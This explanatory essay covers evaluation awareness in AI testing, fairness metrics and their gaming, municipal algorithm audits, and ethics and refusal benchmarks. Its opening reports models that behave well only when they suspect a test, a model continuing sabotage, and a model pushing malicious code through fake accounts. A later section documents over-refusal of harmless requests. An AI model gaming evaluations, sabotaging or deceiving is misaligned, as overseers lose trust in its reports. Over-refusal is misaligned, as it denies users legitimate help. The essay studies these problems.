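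A good result from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence than the same result from one that doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes to be real. If it behaved the same way in tests, the chance of 100 clean runs would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such a model. Now suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 of the 100 runs. It could then misbehave in only four runs, and the chance that all four are clean is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence against such a model.

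Evidence that a model suspects a test does not show that it changed its behaviour. *Evaluation invariance*, cheema's term for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it, matters more. In its published guidance, Anthropic allows Claude to suspect a test but asks it to behave consistently anyway. Tests have also found bad behaviour despite such awareness. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because of growing evaluation awareness.

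In at least one case, awareness of being tested seems to have improved models' behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* describes a training method that substantially reduced scheming by reasoning models, and attributes part of the improvement to the models' awareness of the test. For newer models, it is often unclear whether such awareness explains better behaviour. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software developer during an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

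That incident also shows that suspicion can accompany worse behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

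A tester could find out how much a particular model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the results. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or even of its direction. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, an outside tester, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment at all.

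## Does enforcing a fairness metric make a system fair?

Developers of software that sorts loan or job applicants can enforce a fairness metric during training by having an algorithm search for the most accurate model that satisfies it. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out that anyone who does this assumes an exception to the law, because the metric has to remain a good sign of fairness after it becomes a target.

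### Three metrics that conflict

Let A be a loan applicant's group and Y the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. Let Ŷ be the lender's decision, which is 1 for an approval.

*Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

*Equalised odds* requires the same approval rate among people who would repay, and also among people who would not:

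P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

The rate for y = 1 is the true positive rate, and the rate for y = 0 is the false positive rate.

*Calibration* applies to models that give each person a score R, an estimated probability of repaying. It requires a score to mean what it appears to mean in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) = r

All three sound reasonable, but they conflict when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who would repay. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B. A lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. It therefore approves 76 applicants in group A (72 who would repay and 4 who would not) but only 55 in group B (45 and 10), which violates demographic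 parity. An approval also means different things in the two groups, since 95% of the approved borrowers in A repay but only 82% of those in B.

Under equalised odds, the gap in approval rates is always

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (base rate in A − base rate in B)

Under equalised odds, the gap in approval rates between groups A and B is the difference between the approval rates for good and bad risks, multiplied by the difference in the groups' base rates. Here that is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves good and bad risks equally often, which would make its decisions no better than chance at separating them. A perfect model would satisfy both equalised odds and calibration, but it would still approve 80 of every 100 applicants in A and 50 of every 100 in B.

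The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that helps US courts decide whether defendants awaiting trial are too dangerous to release. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often regardless of race. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) explain in *Fairness Hacking* that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides, because the overall reoffending rate was higher for black defendants. ProPublica was in effect applying half of equalised odds and Northpointe was applying calibration, and better data would not have settled which matters more in a courtroom.

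### When a metric matches fairness

Weerts and colleagues argue that someone has to settle that moral question before any metric can mean much. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a distribution of outcomes is fair depends on why the groups differ and on how the decision affects people.
2. A fairness metric uses only people's groups, the decisions and sometimes the recorded outcomes, which reveal neither of these things.
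3. A metric therefore tracks fairness only when certain moral and empirical assumptions hold.
4. An algorithm that enforces the metric looks for the most accurate way to make the numbers equal, and takes no account of those assumptions.

They conclude that such an algorithm can meet the number and still treat people unfairly.

A metric can differ between groups for several reasons. Unjust circumstances may have kept people from developing an ability, as when a talented student has no access to a good school. The records may be wrong, for example if clerks were more lenient with men who repaid late. Or the model may make worse predictions for one group from accurate records, for example if a disease has different symptoms in women. The same decision can also matter more to some people than to others. A job interview usually matters more to someone without a job.

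Demographic parity is a plausible measure of fairness when the groups have equal potential, unjust circumstances explain the gap between them, and everyone benefits from a positive decision. Interviews for qualified candidates may meet these conditions, but medical treatment usually doesn't. Suppose 30 of 100 people in one group will develop a disease, compared with 10 of 100 in another, because the first group lives where nutritious food is hard to get. A perfect test would select 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second for treatment. If a hospital enforced demographic parity by treating 20 from each group, at least ten people in the first group who need treatment would go without it, and at least ten in the second who don't need it would be exposed to its severe side effects. The hospital's policy would also leave in place the unjust lack of access to nutritious food that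 caused the gap.

Equalised odds is more suitable when the records are accurate, the base rates are equal and the model makes more mistakes about one group. It is a poor guide when the records are biased. If doctors have often missed a disease in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group, because the testers check its predictions against the doctors' diagnoses.

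The fourth premise concerns enforcement. Suppose managers underrate every member of one group by about the same amount, and a hiring model learns from their appraisals. An employer who lowers the hiring threshold for that group by the same amount corrects the error. Now suppose a disease often produces no symptoms in one group, so a test misses many cases there. A hospital can enforce demographic parity by treating more people from that group, but it has no evidence about which of them are ill. In both cases, the algorithm makes the same adjustment for records that understate one group's qualifications or illness, but only the employer's adjustment reaches the right people.

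In *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, Favier and Calders (2024) describe an employer who has to hire equal numbers of men and women, and who picks the five best men but chooses five women at random. This meets the requirement, but the best women lose their chance, and the women who are hired will probably perform worse than the men, which may reinforce the prejudice the rule was meant to counter. Favier and Calders call this cherry-picking, and prove that under certain conditions the best solution to a fairness optimisation problem includes it even though nobody asked for it. They also prove that a few metrics avoid the problem.

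Only part of Weerts and colleagues' argument illustrates Goodhart's law. Demographic parity was never a good measure of fair treatment for a disease that is more common in one group. Their example of hiring women at random does fit the law. Equal hiring would have been some evidence of fair treatment in an office with no target, but it stops being evidence once the employer can achieve it by choosing women at random.

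Weerts and colleagues say that fairness metrics are "particularly sensitive" to Goodhart's law, but they don't compare them with other metrics. Their examples, which they acknowledge are simplified, show how enforcing a fairness metric can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Levelling down

Their main example is an algorithm that Moritz Hardt and others proposed for adjusting a finished model. It gives each group its own cut-off score. If that isn't enough to equalise the odds, it also decides at random for some people whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

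A yes-or-no test for a deadly disease shows the effect of the randomness. In group A, the test finds 90 of 100 ill people and wrongly flags 10 of 100 healthy ones. In group B, it finds 70 of 100 ill people and wrongly flags 30 of 100 healthy ones. A hospital can equalise the odds by replacing half of group A's results, picked at random, with the toss of a fair coin. Among the ill people in A, the test still finds 45 and the coin picks 25 more by chance, which makes 70. Among the healthy people, the test wrongly flags 5 and the coin 25, which makes 30.

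The test now satisfies equalised odds exactly. Twenty more ill people in group A go untreated, and twenty more healthy people receive a treatment with severe side effects. In group B, the test still misses 30 ill people and wrongly flags 30 healthy ones. Philosophers call this *levelling down* and use it as an objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself.

A cleverer adjustment would not help group B either, because moving a cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another without making the test more informative. Unless the hospital finds a better test for group B, it can equalise the odds only by worsening the results for group A. It could even satisfy equalised odds by treating no one, since the true and false positive rates would then be zero in both groups.

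Hardt's algorithm is less crude than the coin, because it randomises only between the two cut-offs, where the model's predictions are supposed to be uncertain. But Weerts and colleagues note that nothing limits how far apart the cut-offs can be, so in an extreme case everyone in a group could get a random result. Scores near the cut-off may also be a poor guide to how uncertain a case is. And two patients with identical records can get different results, with no reason for the difference that either could challenge.

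Weerts and colleagues also partly defend randomisation when people compete for limited places. If an employer can interview only so many candidates, a place that one group loses can go to another. If the second group has suffered historical injustice, its members may have a claim to that place. No one has such a claim in the disease example, because treating fewer people in group A does nothing for group B.

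This defence depends on how the employer reaches equality. Suppose the same figures describe a hiring test, with qualified candidates in place of ill people. Before the coin tosses, the employer invites 90 qualified and 10 unqualified candidates from group A. Afterwards it invites 70 qualified and 30 unqualified candidates, which is still 100 people. Twenty qualified members of A lose their interviews to twenty unqualified members of A, and group B gains nothing. Tossing coins frees places for B only if more than half of A's applicants are qualified. With 150 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants, for example, invitations to group A fall from 140 to 120.

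### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to enforce a fairness metric on a real system. A caseworker there checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first check.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful with its welfare model, because another algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted experts, ran bias tests, chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier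 benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model from the city, along with totals of its right and wrong decisions for different groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
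| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation, so the base rates differed and no adjustment could have made all four rows equal. The base rates are themselves uncertain because the staff who labelled the cases had to use subjective judgement, as the city admitted.

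The city decided to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but if the share for non-Dutch applicants fell to 13.7% and the base rates stayed the same, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still face a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. This is because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants are in that position, so each of them bears more of the risk.

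To reach its target, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the opposite. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates.

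The improvement substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly on average, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes.

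In mid-2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

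More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people on welfare, so the model's cut-off was probably far too low for ordinary applicants. That would account for the extra investigations but not for the reversed bias, which Lighthouse Reports finds harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in six.

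Amsterdam chose its fairness metric for stated reasons and met it on one set of applications, but then found that the result did not carry over to the next set, even though nobody had gamed the metric. A benchmark score may likewise not carry over to new questions. Developers enforce a fairness metric on past data, and people who apply later may differ from those in the data.

The metric also did not measure whether applicants would be better or worse off. The city had presented its plan to a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, and one member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled wanting to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Equal shares of wrongful flags do not show this, because a city can equalise them by investigating either fewer innocent migrants or more innocent Dutch people. In the pilot, the total number of investigations rose.

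### How to reach four-fifths

Employers can easily meet the most widely used fairness threshold in American hiring without treating anyone better. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an employer calculates each group's *impact ratio* by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The Commission generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure harms the group. Such a ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, and the Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

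Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and an employer selects 300 from the first and 200 from the second. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.67. The employer can raise it to 0.8 in several ways:

| Change | New rates | What happens to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Select 40 more from the second group | 30% and 24% | 40 people gain a place |
| Select 50 fewer from the first group | 25% and 20% | 50 people lose a place and nobody gains one |
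| Stop counting 167 rejected applicants from the second group | 30% and 24% | Nothing changes |

An employer with exactly 500 places could instead move 23 of them from the first group to the second, which gives a ratio of just over 0.8.

The published ratio is the same each time, so a reader can't tell from it whether anybody benefited. Cutting 50 places is levelling down. Dropping 167 people from the count is the clearest case of gaming, though it need not involve obvious fraud. The employer might count only applicants who finished an online questionnaire, and find that many rejected members of the second group had not finished it. Even selecting 40 more people, which looks like the honest method, can go wrong if the employer picks them at random, like the five women in Favier and Calders' example.

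### Choosing the test afterwards

An employer can also look for a calculation that makes its results look fairer, without changing the applicants or the count. Meding and Hagendorff call this *fairness hacking*, after *p-hacking*, in which scientists try many analyses and report the one that gives a statistically significant result.

One way to game a fairness metric is to keep the metric but change which characteristics the analysis includes, such as sex, age or disability. At the usual 5% significance level, someone who tests 20 characteristics that make no difference has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent case of discrimination. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25% in this case.

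That remedy assumes that the researcher wants to find something but, as Meding and Hagendorff note, a company usually hopes to find nothing. Suppose that a gap between men and women would arise by chance only 1% of the time, which makes it significant when tested alone. If the company adds 19 irrelevant characteristics and applies the correction, the same gap is no longer significant. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to register its list of characteristics before it sees any results, as some scientists do with their experiments.

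In the other form, the company tries several metrics and reports only the one it passes. Amsterdam could have done this by publishing only the last row of the table, in which non-Dutch applicants fare better. Meding and Hagendorff consider the defences against this form to be at an early stage, and the conflict between metrics makes the problem harder. When base rates differ, every imperfect model fails some metric, so failing one does not prove that a system is unfair, and a company can nearly always give a respectable reason for preferring another. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of the COMPAS dispute of fairness hacking, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether someone chose a metric on principle or after seeing the results.

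Combining people into broad groups can also hide unequal treatment within them. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups: black men, black women, white men and white women. It hires half of the black men, half of the white women and no one else. The hiring rate is then 25% for men, for women, for black applicants and for white applicants, so every impact ratio for sex or race alone is a perfect 1, even though no black woman or white man got a job. This is an extreme case of what researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

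### New York's bias audits

New York City made the impact ratio a legal requirement. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

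The law requires audits to report impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, which would expose the employer who hired no black women. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law's main effect therefore has to come from people who read the audits and respond to them.

They have had little to read. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. (Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination.)

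The gap doesn't prove that hundreds of companies are breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer who gives the output and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Outsiders can't tell from a website with no audit whether the law applies to that employer, and *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem.

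An employer who receives an embarrassing audit can also stop using the tool or decide that the audit requirement never applied to it. The published audits may therefore look better than a complete set would, as published Chatbot Arena scores did when developers could test in private.

53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found include at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier study of 13 reports, in which 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would include at least one. With so many ratios, a single low one is weak evidence of discrimination, and an employer can truthfully say that nearly all of its ratios pass.

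The ratios themselves are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculation leaves those people out. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose an employer selected 240 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to a group, or 24%, and the top group's selection rate is 30%. The published ratio is then 0.8. Suppose also that another 200 applicants did not state their race. If all 200 belonged to the group and the employer rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.22. Missing answers can therefore have the same effect as dropping 167 rejected applicants, without anyone intending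 it.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they concede is unlikely. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

The law's rules cause further problems. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. For tools that score candidates, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median but men have the ten highest scores, the ratio is 1, even though an employer who interviews the top ten will interview only men.

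Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects 30 from one and 15 from the other, for a ratio of 0.5. Other employers using the same tool together have 900 applicants from each group and select 270 and 243. The pooled ratio is 0.86, and the first employer can publish that figure as its own audit.

The law allows test data when there is too little real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit measured how the tool treats people. Only 16% of the reports relied on test data, so these are among the worst cases, but they show how little the rules exclude. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that the auditor had failed.

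The city did not catch many of these problems. In an investigation published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCWP had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

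DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Better enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits and correct their mistakes, but it couldn't stop the use of the median or the pooled data, because the law permits both.

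### Metrics as diagnostics

Favier and Calders conclude that people should use fairness metrics to describe a model, not as targets to optimise. Their practical advice is less strict, since it still enforces a metric. They recommend that developers first train a well-calibrated model and then adjust the cut-off until it meets the desired fairness criterion. Because the adjustment is a separate, visible step, people can see who gains and who loses and argue about it. An algorithm that optimises accuracy and fairness together may reach the same number by cherry-picking, perhaps without anyone noticing.

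Separate cut-offs for different groups are controversial because they hold people to different standards. Weerts and colleagues think they can still be right when someone knows why the groups differ, as with the managers who marked everyone in one group down by the same amount. Their argument therefore allows enforcement in some cases, but it rules out treating equal numbers as proof that the enforcement worked.

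Weerts has since written a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on whether these methods match the law, and Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* summarises the findings. If an employer's algorithm selects more men than women, a metric can measure the difference, but it cannot determine whether the employer had a good reason for it or which population to compare with. The institute therefore advises organisations to have a data scientist, a legal expert and someone who knows the field examine the figures together.

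Companies can ignore a metric that serves only as a diagnostic. New York's law sets no target, and it produced only a few audits. Those audits would have been poor diagnostics even for someone who tried to use them, and a legal minimum of 0.8 would have given employers a stronger reason to exploit the missing data and the pooling. A regulator could instead treat a low ratio as grounds for an investigation, which is close to how the Commission describes its own rule. Employers would still want to avoid an investigation, so the regulator would need the data behind the ratio, including how many applicants the auditor left out and why.

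In Amsterdam the metrics were most useful when the city used them to look for problems. It used them to find the first model's bias against migrants, and later the reversed bias in the pilot, which gave the city a reason to stop. The city had also run the same test on its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When it abandoned Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

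## Can a benchmark score measure ethical behaviour?

Amsterdam could judge its welfare model by counting the people it flagged. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so developers have no comparable count of its overall conduct. They rely instead on benchmarks made up of questions about moral choices, stereotypes or dangerous requests.

### Three kinds of test

In a *moral judgement test*, the model reads about a situation and chooses what someone should do. For example, a self-driving car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, an online game, collected people's answers to many questions like this. A tester can give the model a point each time it chooses what most players chose. Other tests adapt questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the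 designers of these tests define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do.

The best-known *bias test* is BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for QA. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which one is strong. The right answer is "not answerable", because the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. Other BBQ questions include the answer in the text, to check whether the model follows a stereotype instead. Companies usually report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

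A *refusal test* consists of requests that a model should turn down. HarmBench has about 400. Half ask directly for something harmful, a quarter hide the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. HELM Safety, a public comparison of models, has two AI judges rate each answer on a five-point scale and averages their ratings. A model that declined to supply a whole chapter of a recent novel, for example, would get full marks.

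A model's safety score can depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the questions from five refusal tests and graded every answer with all five tests' scoring methods. On the questions from one test, ForbiddenQuestions, that test's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the method from another test, JailbreakBench, rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts nearly any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench checks for specific harmful details. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places when the scoring method changed, but one model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks.

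### Is there an answer key?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that an ethics benchmark is impossible because there is no agreed truth to score the answers against. They start with moral dilemmas, which AI researchers often borrow from philosophy. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Someone who simply counts deaths would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would refuse to push, because that uses a person merely as a means. Philosophers designed these cases to bring out such disagreements, so a tester who marks one answer as correct is taking a side in the disagreement.

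A tester can avoid deciding which answers are right by scoring the model against majority opinion, as with the Moral Machine. But the score then measures how well the model matches what a group of people say they would do, and the group may be wrong.

LaCroix and Luccioni add that any answer key assumes moral claims can be true or false and that we can find out which are true. Many philosophers deny this. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a position, but they object to researchers who assume an answer without noticing. Even if moral facts exist, no test can cover every situation a model will meet, and a mistake in a rare situation may be serious.

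LaCroix and Luccioni's argument shows less than they claim. Spelling tests work well even though correct spelling is only a convention, and a tester can likewise state a moral standard and measure how well a model keeps to it. LaCroix and Luccioni might accept much of this, since they recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics" and saying whose values they are. Their point about rare situations applies to coding tests too. It is a good reason not to expect too much from a high score, but it doesn't justify giving up testing.

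One reply to the objection is to test only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a request for help with fraud. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that this works for some subjects. They checked whether model rankings for the same harm on different benchmarks were more similar than rankings for different harms on a single benchmark. This was true for only four of ten kinds of harm, including fraud and adult content but not privacy, political campaigning or hate. Clear cases may also be so easy that they don't distinguish between models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, report that on three of HELM Safety's four refusal sets, the average pass rate is between 92% and 94%.

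Another reply is to use several standards and name each one. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) includes 150 cases that test whether a model can reason within five major ethical theories, and the models tested favoured some theories over others. A tester could do the same with the moral views of different societies. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures. Researchers can check the answers to these tests because the questions are about what a theory implies or what people believe. Someone still has to decide which standard a model should follow when the standards conflict.

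Testers can also score the reasoning instead of the verdict, as MoReBench does for most of its cases and as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend in *Beyond Verdicts*. Two doctors may disagree about whether to continue a treatment but agree that a model's argument overlooked the patient's wishes. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same case, testers can tell without an answer key that at least one verdict is wrong. But whoever lists the considerations a good argument should mention draws on their own values, and a model can learn to mention those considerations. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that a model may say it could be wrong and still be badly overconfident.

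### Approved answers and moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model may perform well without being competent in this sense. People have rated AI's ethical advice above that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, but those ratings only show good performance.

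The distinction matters because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will face. Haas and colleagues argue that competence would be the best evidence that a model will also behave well in the rest.

A test of competence needs new questions because models have been trained on the standard moral puzzles and centuries of commentary, so they can give a good answer from memory. The questions should also be hard to answer by guessing what the tester wants to hear, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. One of the researchers' examples involves artificial insemination and an unusually complicated family.

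The tester should vary each question. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he spent Monday evening. The verdict should change if he was planning her surprise party, but not if the evening was Tuesday instead. A model that condemns every lie handles the change of day correctly but gets the party wrong, while one that reacts to any new detail may get the party right but also change its verdict for Tuesday. Passing both kinds of check is much better evidence of competence than a high score on either. The tester should also vary the wording and format. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

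In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier tests and found that most make the task too easy by highlighting the morally important facts in each scenario. A person giving advice usually has to pick those facts out from irrelevant detail. Few tests check whether a model notices that it needs more information before it can judge.

Nobody has yet run the full set of tests that Haas and colleagues propose. May doubts that current models have moral competence but thinks future ones might. Even passing all the tests would show only that a model's judgements follow the right reasons. The model might still act differently when given a task and some tools, or when it does not detect that it is being tested.

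### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request gets full marks on HarmBench but is useless. A developer can also raise the score by making the model more cautious about anything that sounds dangerous. The model then refuses more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this *over-refusal* and have built separate tests for it, including OR-Bench, in which the model should answer every question.

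Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They used a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from which questions it passes and how hard those questions are. Ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on the hardest part of OR-Bench, which means the models that were best at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The researchers named the underlying quality "refusal strictness".

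Much of the difference between two models' refusal scores may therefore come from how cautious they are rather than how well they recognise harm. The finding doesn't show that developers made their models stricter to score well, since they may just have been careful. The trade-off with over-refusal is not inevitable, because the same study found that two other tests, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, measured something distinct from strictness and did not share it.

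The scoring formula can make blanket caution look good even when the test includes harmless cases. In R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records the model catches). If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe has a precision of π and a recall of 1, which gives

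F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading anything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A score that averaged accuracy on safe records with accuracy on unsafe ones would give the program only 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

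A refusal score also combines several abilities. Stewart and colleagues studied the HarmBench results of 81 AI models, holding some results back to test predictions. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, disguised requests and copyright predicted the held-back results clearly better than any model with a single ability. A developer could therefore raise a HarmBench score considerably by training an AI model not to recite copyrighted text, without making it less helpful to hackers.

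### Declining to tell groups apart

On BBQ questions like the one about Maria and John, a model can get full marks by always answering that the text doesn't give the answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 bias tests and found that a model could likewise get a perfect score on 32 of them by never treating groups differently (*Fairness through Difference Awareness*, 2025).

Sometimes, however, treating groups differently is correct. A synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A clothing shop that bans headwear for staff may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, as a well-known case of an AI ignoring a difference that mattered.

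They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, the groups differ in a relevant way in half of the questions and should be treated alike in the other half. They then calculated two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

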